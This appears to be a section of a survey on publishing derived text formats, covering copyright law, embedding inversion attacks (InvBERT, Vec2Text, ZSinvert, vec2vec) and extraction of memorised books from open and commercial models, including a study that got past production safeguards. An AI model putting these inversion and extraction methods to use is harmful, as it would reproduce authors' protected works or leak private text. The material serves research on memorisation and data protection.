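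Schöch and colleagues recommend segments of around 50 tokens. They think someone might recover several longer passages if segments have fewer than ten tokens, but say experiments would have to establish how segment length affects recovery. The number of possible token orders within a segment overstates the protection, since most orders are gibberish that a language model can quickly discard.

In *Reconstructing Shuffled Text*, Du, Ackerschewski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model to rebuild texts from derived formats. The results were mixed but on the whole not very successful, and the researchers hope this will encourage scholars to publish more derived data. The findings are reassuring, but this was only the first of a planned series of experiments, and models have improved considerably since.

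A model that has memorised the book could generate the wording of a page and check it against the word counts, but most of the recovered text would then come from the model.

Masking hides some of the words but keeps their order. One version that Schöch and colleagues describe replaces function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, with their part of speech. The harbour sentence becomes "ARTICLE harbour master wound ARTICLE clock CONJUNCTION ARTICLE clock forgot ARTICLE harbour". Seven of the twelve words remain, and most readers could fill in the rest.

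Schöch and colleagues concede that readers may recognise the text, especially if it keeps its proper names, but doubt that anyone could restore a whole book. Copyright would apply even if someone restored only a few pages. Grisse considers a text an adapted copy if it only replaces each word with its dictionary form, because readers can still follow a protected plot. She thinks deleting several word classes will often, but not always, remove the protected expression.

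Replacing the other words with their parts of speech is safer. A reader cannot tell from "The NOUN NOUN VERB the NOUN and the NOUN VERB the NOUN" that the original sentence mentioned harbours or clocks, but the function words that authorship studies rely on are still there.

A different approach is to publish codes in place of words. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) proposes a format based on hashes, which a computer calculates from the words but cannot directly turn back into them. To use the corpus, a researcher needs her own, nearly identical copy of the text. In the paper's tests, attempts to rebuild a work without such a copy produced something very different from the original. Any such scheme has to deal with an attacker who hashes every word in a dictionary and looks up the matches.

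### The German legal test

Raue and Schöch (2020), in *Zugang zu großen Textkorpora des 20. und 21. Jahrhunderts*, summarise two workshops at which lawyers and literary scholars discussed when a format can be published freely. They conclude that publication requires neither permission nor an exception if nobody can recognise protected elements of the original in the published data or reconstruct the original with proportionate effort.

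Grisse bases the first condition on *Pelham*, the Court of Justice ruling on the two-second Kraftwerk sample. She argues that its recognisability test should apply to texts as well as recordings. The test is whether an average reader with no prior information can recognise the work when comparing the data directly with the original, not whether the author can.

The second condition is less certain. Grisse compares a derived format to a jigsaw puzzle, which most people would call a copy of its picture even before it is assembled. She argues that research data are different because scholars publish word sequences to make their analysis verifiable, not for others to reassemble, and an ordinary reader would find reconstruction very laborious. She would consider the purpose of publication, the effort of reconstruction, whether anyone could enjoy the work as a result, and the interests on each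 side. On that basis, a court could find that the format is not a copy even if reconstruction is theoretically possible. But no court had decided the point when she wrote, and she advises publishers to rule out reconstruction as far as they can.

Grisse's argument depends on judges weighing interests when they define a copy. She notes, however, that the legal scholar Matthias Leistner sees the Court of Justice moving towards defining the exclusive rights strictly and leaving the weighing of interests to the exceptions. If he is right, a publisher's good intentions would not help. The Munich court's ruling against Suno was similarly strict.

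Copyright can also protect short fragments on their own. Raue and Schöch mention a Munich appeals court ruling that protected a thirteen-word rhyming couplet. They regard five-word sequences as safe for most kinds of text and expect a frequency cut-off to remove most unusual ones. For any that remain, they rely on section 57 of the German Copyright Act, which permits the incidental inclusion of a work in other material. They reason that people analyse a large corpus statistically and wouldn't notice a stray protected phrase.

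Grisse is more cautious, because courts have not worked out how the provision applies to texts. The provision seems unsuited to a corpus made up entirely of fragments, where each fragment is part of the main content. Press articles need particular care because publishers' related right does not require originality and exempts only single words and very short extracts.

The German test also relies on nobody else supplying the missing information. Grisse tolerates a theoretical possibility of reconstruction only if the publisher withholds the tools for it. But HathiTrust has already published word counts for every page of millions of modern books, and these could help someone fill the gaps in a masked version.

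Du (2024), in *Shifting Sentiments*, says that publishing such texts does not violate copyright law because people cannot read them. That is too broad, since unreadable data can still be a copy. The hashing paper's standard of "practical non-reconstructability" is better because it depends on what someone could recover. Libraries and universities are still working out the details. One project, described in the Trier Center for Digital Humanities' *Researching with derivatives*, plans to produce a legally reviewed overview of formats and test them in two pilot studies.

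### Search indexes and snippets in the United States

*Copyright*, a guide to the law of text mining by Bamman, Butler and colleagues, gives the example of a researcher who wants to process a large collection of novels and publish the results. The closest precedents in the United States are two fair use rulings by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a writers' organisation challenged HathiTrust's digital copies of more than ten million works. Anyone could search the full text, but for books in copyright the results showed only the page numbers where a term appeared and how often. The court held that copying entire books to make them searchable was fair use. It considered the database highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose, and found that the search did not compete with the books.

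Someone who searched HathiTrust for every word in the dictionary would get much the same page-level counts as the Extracted Features dataset provides. The ruling therefore supports publishing such counts, although the court considered a search service, not a bulk download.

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) went further because Google displayed text from the books. Google had scanned more than 20 million books and showed up to three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page. Repeating a search always produced the same snippets. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in ten, and it showed none from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a snippet might be all a reader needed. The Authors Guild's researchers spent weeks trying to recover text through searches and got at most 16% of a book, in scattered fragments.

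The court held that both the search tool and the snippets were fair use. It noted that the scans made n-gram research possible and rejected the claim that authors have an exclusive right to supply this kind of information about their books. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

The court thus considered how much text a determined person could recover. By that measure, a table of five-word sequences from one recent novel looks much riskier than Google's snippets. The table contains every word of the book, and Gallé and Tealdi's method joins the sequences into blocks of several lines, leaving only the order of the blocks uncertain. Antsen writes on a Temple University site that sharing extracted features is legal. This is sound for word frequencies and parts of speech, but the term "extracted features" could also cover the five-word table.

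### The formats compared

| Format | What it keeps | What someone can recover | Legal assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts for a whole book | Words and their frequencies | No passages, unless the text is very short | Schöch and colleagues consider it clearly lawful |
| Word counts by page (Extracted Features) | Frequencies, parts of speech, page order, some line data | Possibly the text of very short pages | Low risk for ordinary pages; *HathiTrust* supports it in the United States |
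| Words shuffled within segments of 50 to 100 words | All words and the order of segments | Little, judging by the mixed results of Du and colleagues | Raue and Schöch consider it promising; no court has tested it |
| Words shuffled within segments of under ten words | All words and their approximate position | Possibly several longer passages | Risky |
| Five-word sequences from one book | All words and their local order | Certain blocks averaging 55 words in the Gutenberg tests | Likely to contain protected text |
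| Five-word sequences from millions of books, with a cut-off (Google Books) | Common phrases and their yearly frequency | Mostly stock phrases, perhaps much-quoted lines | Low risk; the *Google* ruling favours such research |
| Text with function words masked | Content words in their original order | Much of the wording, at least in simple sentences | Depends on the text; safer without names |
| Text with content words masked | Function words and grammatical structure | Little of the wording from this file alone | Low risk, but other published data may fill the gaps |
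| Dictionary forms in their original order | Nearly all the content and its sequence | The plot and much of the wording | Grisse considers it an adapted copy |
| Hashed text | Codes in place of words | Very little without a nearly identical copy | Depends on how well the codes resist attack |

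## Recovering text from embeddings and encoders

Most derived text formats protect a text by removing its word order. Embeddings keep the order and much of the meaning, so scholars can use them to classify texts, identify authors or trace borrowed passages. In 2021 Kugler and colleagues asked whether libraries could publish protected novels in this form.

### One vector per token or one per passage

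An encoder such as BERT starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a series of layers, which mix in information from the rest of the sentence. The output still has one vector per token, in the original order, and each vector still identifies its token. Anyone who can match the vectors to their tokens can therefore recover the sentence.

Search systems usually need a single vector for a whole passage so they can quickly find the passages closest to a query. Many encoders produce it by pooling, for example by averaging the token vectors, which reduces the harbour sentence from a dozen or so vectors to one. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) gives pooling as the reason recovering a sentence is hard, since the file no longer contains a separate vector for each token.

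A single vector has enough capacity to store a short text. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 15 bits and specifying 32 takes about 480. A vector of 768 numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, takes up 24,576 bits, about fifty times what a 32-token passage needs. Whether the wording survives therefore depends on how the encoder uses that capacity.

### InvBERT

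Kugler and colleagues imagined a library that publishes token embeddings of its books, and considered three kinds of release. In a white-box release, the encoder and tokeniser are open to everyone. In a black-box release, both are available only as a service. In a gray-box release, the library publishes the tokeniser but offers the encoder only as a service.

Reversing BERT's calculations algebraically would not recover the books, because some of the steps have no inverse. Trying every possible sentence is infeasible, since there are about 2 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible sequences of fifteen tokens.

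Training a decoder, the second model that turns embeddings back into words, is much easier. An outsider can make the training pairs from ordinary text, without using any of the library's books.

In the gray-box case, each vector corresponds to one entry in a known vocabulary, so the decoder only has to choose the right entry. In the black-box case, the outsider doesn't know how the encoder splits words, so she has to train her own tokeniser and a larger decoder that takes in all the vectors for a sentence and writes the text token by token. Both decoders were small by current standards, with 24 million and 93 million parameters. Kugler and colleagues trained them on a single graphics card, and each pass through the data took up to eight hours.

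The training texts were fan fiction, which resembles contemporary novels, and older books from Project Gutenberg. The full training sets had 5.9 million lines of fan fiction (action stories) and 2.7 million lines from the older books. The table gives the percentage of new lines from the same kind of text that the decoders recovered without error.

| Share of training lines used | Fan fiction, gray-box | Fan fiction, black-box | Older books, gray-box | Older books, black-box |
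|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.3% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 75.3% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 49.2% |
| 1% | 79.0% | 40.1% | 50.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 21.8% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 0.7% |

The lines were short, averaging about 66 characters in the fan fiction and 99 in the older books. A decoder trained on the action stories also worked on the older books, where it recovered 87% of lines exactly with the tokeniser and 53% without it. Many of the errors were small, and a novel with a few hundred such errors would still be a copy. When trained on 1% of the data, for example, the gray-box decoder changed only one word of a *Harry Potter* quotation, replacing "inferiors" with "subordinates".

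Kugler and colleagues did not test the white-box release, because any method that works with less access also works with more. They concluded that even the black-box release was unsafe and advised libraries against publishing such embeddings. Limiting how much text outsiders can submit may be a partial remedy, because the black-box decoder recovered almost nothing with about 6,000 lines of fan fiction. But a library cannot limit queries to an encoder that anyone can download, such as standard BERT.

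### Recovering a passage from one vector

Passage embeddings looked safer because earlier methods could recover only about half the words in a passage from its vector, and hardly ever in the right order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which reconstructs a passage by repeated correction. A first model guesses the text from the vector. The program embeds the guess with the original encoder, compares the result with the target vector, and gives the difference to a second model, which revises the text. The program can repeat this for dozens of rounds and can work on several versions at once, keeping those whose vectors are closest to the target.

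One test passage was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist. The first guess had his name right but gave his birth date as 11 August 1974. The second guess had the correct year, 1954. The third also had the correct day and birthplace, and the fourth added a missing comma.

Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words) from embeddings made with GTR-base, a public encoder. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they exactly recovered 60.9% of passages at that length but only 8% at around 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still scored 84 out of 100 for having the right words. In a simpler version of the test, 52% of reconstructions were exact after 50 rounds when the program could use the encoder to embed its guesses, and 4.2% when it couldn't. Training required about five million pairs of texts and embeddings, which cost about $35 from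 OpenAI at 2023 prices.

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment using the models the original team had put online, without training any themselves, and got 94%. They also found that the models work best on passages of the length used in training. A model trained for 128 tokens scored only 4.8% on 32-token passages embedded with ada-002.

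A test of Vec2Text on leaked passwords helps answer the legal question of whether the recovered text comes from the embeddings or from guesses at plausible English. Vec2Text recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones (typically strings like "tribon1399") and 4% of hard ones. Nobody could predict such strings from ordinary usage, so the embeddings must have contained most of the information.

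The newest figures, from November 2026, are lower. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to two newer commercial encoders and tested texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, exact recovery ranged from 9.8% for code snippets to 47.4% for requests about health, many of which use stock phrases. It was 14.4% for Wikipedia passages, probably the category closest to published prose.

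Elaasar and Lopes's results are weak evidence that newer encoders are safer, because their test allowed only five rounds of correction and pursued one version of the text at a time. It recovered only 9% of the Wikipedia passages from the older GTR-base encoder, against 92% in the original study, so the more limited search probably explains much of the difference. Both commercial encoders leaked more than GTR-base in every category. None of these studies of passage vectors tested novels, so recovery from literary prose could be better or worse.

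### Withholding the encoder

A publisher might try to prevent recovery by keeping the encoder secret. Some recovery methods need no training for a particular encoder, and others need no access to it. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, a method of the first kind. It uses a general language model to propose text and keeps the versions whose embeddings come closest to the target. ZSinvert took 90 seconds per passage and worked on four encoders, but it had to query each one. At 32 tokens, its reconstructions scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 for word overlap, well below Vec2Text's scores.

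Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compared six inversion methods and found that each needed either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The one method that didn't query the encoder used a small set of leaked pairs and scored 0.22 out of 1 for overlap on one dataset and 0.13 on another, which is far from a readable copy.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes vec2vec, a method that needs neither paired data nor access to the encoder. It relies on the observation that different encoders arrange texts in similar patterns, so that two passages about shipwrecks will be close together in each. Vec2vec learned to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, and ZSinvert then produced text from the translations. For some pairs of encoders, a language model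 rated this text as revealing information about 80% of 50 company emails. The text included names, dates and topics, but the wording was rough, and the paper gives no rate of exact recovery. Such a leak is much less serious for copyright than for privacy, because copyright does not protect names and topics.

The translation also needs many embeddings from the unknown encoder. It worked nearly as well with 50,000 as with a million, but badly with 10,000. At 64 tokens per embedding, a novel of 100,000 words would supply about 2,000 embeddings, so a publisher would have to release the embeddings of about 25 novels to give an outsider 50,000.

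Another weakness of secrecy is that outsiders may be able to identify the encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues did this for search systems by submitting odd queries, such as random letters, and checking which documents came back. They assumed that the documents were public and that the encoder was on a list of known candidates.

The other weakness is specific to embeddings of published books. Scholars need the titles and authors for a dataset of embeddings to be of much use, and anyone can buy the books. Kugler and colleagues pointed out that a person who owns some of them could match the text to the vectors and get training pairs without using the encoder. Judging by their table, that person would need quite a few books. A 100,000-word novel has roughly 8,000 lines as long as those in the fan-fiction data, so seven novels would supply about as many pairs as the table's 1% row. Nobody in these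 studies tried this, and matching sentences to vectors could be difficult.

### Internal states of language models

Generative models also compute a vector for each token they process, and researchers sometimes publish these internal states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in the standard type of generative model, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last token if the model starts from random weights and goes through ordinary training. The proof treats the distance between the two prompts' vectors as a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. The proof then shows that the function isn't zero everywhere and that training doesn't push the weights into the thin set.

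They also gave a method, SIPIT, for recovering the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so the first vector depends only on the first token. The program tries tokens until one produces a matching vector, keeps it, and moves to the second position. A fifteen-token text with BERT's vocabulary would need at most 457,830 trials, compared with the 2 × 10<sup>67</sup> combinations that made exhaustive search hopeless for InvBERT. This token-by-token search doesn't work for BERT, because each of its vectors also depends on later tokens.

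In the main test, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tried from the small version of GPT-2, taking 28 seconds on average. They had the model and the vector for every position, which makes this a stronger version of the white-box release. They also proved that the prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but offered no efficient method for doing so.

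An embedding can be unique to a text without the text being recoverable from it, and this distinction matters for copyright. A cryptographic hash of a novel is also unique for practical purposes, but nobody would call its 64 characters a copy of the book. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls a model invertible if someone can actually find a way to invert it, which is closer to what courts ask. *Rep2Text* (2025) used a trained decoder to try to recover text from a single last-token vector. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for texts of 128 and 256 tokens. The recovered text usually kept the topic but lost most of the exact wording.

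### Noise, rounding and longer passages

Adding random noise to embeddings can prevent a decoder designed for clean embeddings from recovering the text. Morris and colleagues measured recovery, on a 100-point scale of similarity to the original wording, and search quality. Without noise, recovery scored 80 and search scored 0.302. A noise level of 0.01 reduced recovery to 10 but search only to 0.296. At 0.1, search stopped working, so the useful range of noise is narrow.

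They had not trained their decoder on noisy embeddings, and later methods handle noise better. Zhang and colleagues report that ZSinvert still works at the same noise level of 0.01, although it recovers the content more than the exact words. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a decoder that learns to remove the noise first. Published embeddings stay online, so the publisher also has to consider methods that appear years later.

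Storing each number with less precision has a similar effect. Seputis and Langerak rounded embeddings to 8 bits, which left search quality virtually unchanged on five datasets. The recovery score fell from 59 to 19 on one of them, but only from 36 to 27 on another, made up of short questions. They too used a decoder trained on the original embeddings.

Pooling more tokens into each vector removes information instead of disguising it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) combined every four tokens into one vector and added noise, and ZSinvert-style attacks then recovered no meaningful wording. The experiment doesn't show whether the pooling or the noise was responsible. Using fewer numbers per vector might also help, but Elaasar and Lopes mention this only as something to test.

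Embedding longer passages is the best-supported way to prevent recovery so far, because exact recovery fell steeply as passages grew from 32 to 81 tokens. However, the embeddings of longer passages are less detailed. One vector per chapter may be enough to compare the subjects of novels, but not to study how an author builds a sentence.

### An encoder released alone

An encoder can raise a copyright problem only for the texts used to train it. BERT is trained to predict hidden words, so it is trained less in producing whole passages than a generative model is.

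*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) provides the closest measurement. It tested Google's T5 models, which combine an encoder with a part that writes text and also learn by filling gaps. The test removed a random 15% of the tokens from training passages and counted a passage as memorised if the model restored all of them. By that measure, T5 models memorised about a tenth as much as generative models of similar size, and larger models memorised more.

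Even this low figure probably overstates the risk of copying. In a passage of 50 tokens, the model receives about 42 and has to predict the other seven or eight, many of which will be words like "the" or "of". Excluding the text that the user supplied, as seems right for any test of what a model contains, leaves a few scattered words. But the test doesn't measure how much someone could recover by starting with a short phrase and having the model fill one gap after another.

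Evidence about BERT itself is more limited, and later papers summarise it differently. It comes mainly from a 2021 study by Lehman and colleagues of a BERT model trained on hospital notes. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) cites such work as showing a risk of leaks, especially where notes repeat the same text. Morris and colleagues say that Lehman's team tried to recover names and other sensitive details but failed to recover exact text. Both can be true, since a model may reveal that a patient had a certain illness without reproducing a sentence from the patient's notes.

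Kugler and colleagues thought that extracting text from trained models posed little threat to literature, because it yields isolated fragments rather than a chosen book. The extraction of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B shows that this view is out of date for large generative models, but it still fits the evidence for encoders. The riskiest case would be a large encoder trained repeatedly on a small set of books, which none of these studies measured.

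### The legal test applied

None of the rulings described so far concerned embeddings, so any assessment relies on the general definition of a copy. A good starting point is Raue and Schöch's two-part test: whether anyone can recognise protected elements in the data, and whether anyone can reconstruct the original with proportionate effort.

**Embeddings alone.** Token embeddings from a public encoder pass the first half of that test and fail the second. Recovering the text takes one graphics card, some free text and perhaps a few days. It can become easier with time, because once someone trains and posts a decoder, it will work on every book embedded with the same encoder. Under American law, a file of these embeddings is very likely an object from which a person can reproduce the work with the aid of a machine. It makes little difference that the library didn't post the encoder itself,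 for the reasons given in the example of the two files.

A publisher could reply that scholars publish embeddings for analysis, and that Grisse would let a court consider this purpose. But Grisse also relies on reconstruction being very laborious, which it isn't in this case.

How much text can be recovered from passage embeddings depends on the length of the passages. A 100,000-word novel has about 4,000 passages of 32 tokens, and at the 92% rate an outsider would recover some 3,700 of them exactly and in order. If the publisher used 81-token passages and OpenAI's ada-002, the rate would be 8%, and she would recover about 130 exact passages of some 60 words each, plus near-matches for many of the rest. Both estimates assume that fiction is as easy to recover as the web and Wikipedia texts in the experiments. Even a much lower rate would leave many fragments longer than the eleven words in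 *Infopaq*, and some would surely be original enough for protection. Shuffling the passages would hide the plot, but an outsider could still recover the sentences.

Publishing one vector for a whole chapter is probably lawful, since the evidence suggests that the vector preserves little more than the chapter's subject. Current methods recover mostly facts and themes from passage vectors when the encoder is secret, which also favours the publisher. Token embeddings from a secret encoder are harder to assess because someone who owns some of the books may be able to train a decoder.

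Sharing only an unmodified public encoder raises no new question about a novel that was not in its training data. If a scholar has trained the encoder further on protected books, the evidence suggests that it usually contains no substantial recoverable passage. She can check this by hiding parts of distinctive sentences and comparing its guesses with those of the original encoder. If its guesses are no better, a recoverable passage is less likely but still possible.

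Releasing the embeddings together with their encoder would be most useful to scholars, but it also raises the clearest legal problem. The publisher supplies both the encoded text and the means of decoding it, so she can't argue that recovery depends on someone else's tools. Offering the encoder only as an online service helps little unless she severely limits queries.

Releasing an encoder can also make text recoverable from embeddings published earlier. Suppose a scholar trains a private encoder, publishes embeddings of fifty novels, and two years later shares the encoder so that others can reproduce her results. Even if the encoder contains none of the novels' wording, anyone who saved the embeddings can then use it to recover the text.

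## How much text can be recovered from model weights

Researchers test how much text can be recovered from a model's weights by prompting the model and comparing its output with the training text. They can't look up a sentence in the weights the way they could look up a passage's vector in the embeddings of a novel. In the standard experiment, they take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix, about 37 words).

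### The probability of a passage

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token, so a passage either passes or fails. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how such a test can miss text that a model is able to reproduce. They gave the prefix of one training passage to Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix but got the 37th wrong, because the correct token was only the second most probable. When the software instead drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact suffix.

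Hayes and colleagues therefore measure *p*, the probability that the model continues the prefix with the exact suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each calculated on the assumption that all the earlier tokens are correct:

*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>50</sub>

A researcher who has the passage doesn't need to generate anything to find *p*, because running the model once over the whole passage gives the probability of every token. The chance of failure in one try is 1 − *p*, and the chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of getting the suffix at least once in *n* tries is therefore:

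1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Since *p* is a product of 50 numbers, small differences in the probability of each token have a huge effect.

| Probability of each token | *p* for 50 tokens | Tries for better than even odds | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10<sup>-16</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

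If each token has a probability of 0.5, a person making a thousand tries a second would need about 25,000 years for an even chance of getting a fifty-token passage. Length matters just as much. With a probability of 0.9 per word, the last three words of the harbour sentence come out right 73 times in 100, but a passage of fifty tokens does so only about once in 194 tries.

Token probabilities vary more in real passages than in the table. A 50-token passage also has a probability of about 0.001 if 47 of its tokens are practically certain and the other three have a probability of 0.1 each.

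Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, while repeated random sampling extracted 9.04% given enough tries. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

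### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Average rates like these are a poor guide to how much of a particular book can be recovered. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation book by book. Its latest version covers 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team picked half of the books at random. The other half included works by authors who were suing Meta, along with well-known and obscure titles.

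They tested overlapping passages of 100 tokens from each book, starting a new one every ten characters, which produced about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a suffix as extractable if *p* was at least 0.1%. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extractable suffix. The table gives coverage at three stricter cut-offs for the first *Harry Potter* novel and for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

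| Model | Book | *p* of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

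All three models had both books in their training data. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even in the two large Llama models. The team got little more than the copyright notice from any model for David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man*.

Llama 3.1 70B also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, and more than half of the book lay in suffixes that the model would reproduce in about four tries each. Its coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49%, against 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size. Knowing that one model has memorised a book is therefore a poor guide to whether another has.

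The test supplies the true text before every suffix, so recovering a whole novel this way would require already having at least half of it. High coverage alone therefore doesn't show that someone without the book could get it from the model. *Harry Potter* was an exception that needed only the first few words of chapter one. Cooper and colleagues gave those words to Llama 3.1 70B and let it continue from its own output, using a search for highly probable sequences that gives the same result every time. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting, and the team calls the result an extreme case.

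### Ruling out chance

A good model can predict a lot of ordinary English, so its output can match a book's text without the model having memorised it. To check for this, Cooper and colleagues used books from Books3 to test Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole in-copyright books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. These were probably in Phi 4's training data from other sources. A developer who leaves a book out of the training data may therefore still publish a model that has memorised its best-known lines.

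They also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

This reasoning depends on the length of the match. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B with newer passages, too recent to be in that data. When the suffix to be reproduced was only ten tokens long, greedy decoding reproduced it for 7.54% of the training passages and an estimated 1.84% of the newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only newer passage reproduced turned out to overlap with the training data.

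The same paper paired each of four books from Books3 with a later book by the same author, to measure how high a probability a model can assign to unseen prose in a similar style. For Llama 3.1 70B, the highest probabilities ranged from 10<sup>-27</sup> to 10<sup>-21</sup>, depending on the author. A suffix that exceeds its author's maximum is more probable than any comparable unseen text, which is evidence of memorisation.

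By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and a little under a third of Coates's book. Only one suffix from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, met it. But a suffix with a probability of 10<sup>-21</sup> would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> tries to have a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. When Cooper and colleagues allowed 100,000 tries per suffix, they put the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* at 12.3%.

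Both figures for this book and model are defensible. The larger one is good evidence that Meta trained the model on the book and that the training left traces of its wording. It is much weaker evidence of a copy that anyone could use, because a researcher can detect the least probable suffixes only by feeding the model the text she is looking for. If the legal definition of a copy depends on the effort needed to extract it, as Lemley and Cooper tentatively suggest for American law, the smaller figure is more relevant.

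### Nearly exact copies

Copyright also covers nearly exact copies, but they are much harder to measure than exact ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a fifty-token suffix, too many to calculate the probability of each.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker way to estimate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage almost word for word. If a model has memorised a passage, the probable continuations are mostly slight variations on it, so the method keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that differ from the original by no more than five tokens. The true probability may be higher than this total, because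 the search can miss some variants.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3% in Llama 1 13B, but the combined probability of exact and near-exact versions was at least 71.6%. In Llama 2 70B, counting near-exact versions identified 1,606 passages from the novel that the exact test had missed. In about 80% of these, the exact suffix could not appear under the settings used. The differences were often trivial. In one passage, the model was likely to put a space after the dash in "money—that", which was enough to fail the exact test.

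The gap also grows with model size. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, had only 76 such additional passages. For large models, a low score on an exact test is therefore weak evidence that a book is absent.

Even a test that allows five changed tokens in fifty detects only close copies. A translation, or a scene paraphrased sentence by sentence, could also infringe copyright, and neither test would detect it.

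### Commercial and fine-tuned models

Companies that offer a model as an online service add safeguards against reproducing books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such services in August and September 2025 and recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The study tried eleven in-copyright books in all, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed for each service, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results don't show how much the replacements have memorised.

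Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words.

The long passages are solid evidence of memorisation, but the percentages are doubtful. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the percentages include any match of five or more words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could occur in any novel. Cooper adds that some matching words may have come from the prompts, and that the team should have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. In 24 of the 243 combinations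 of book and model, the team reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

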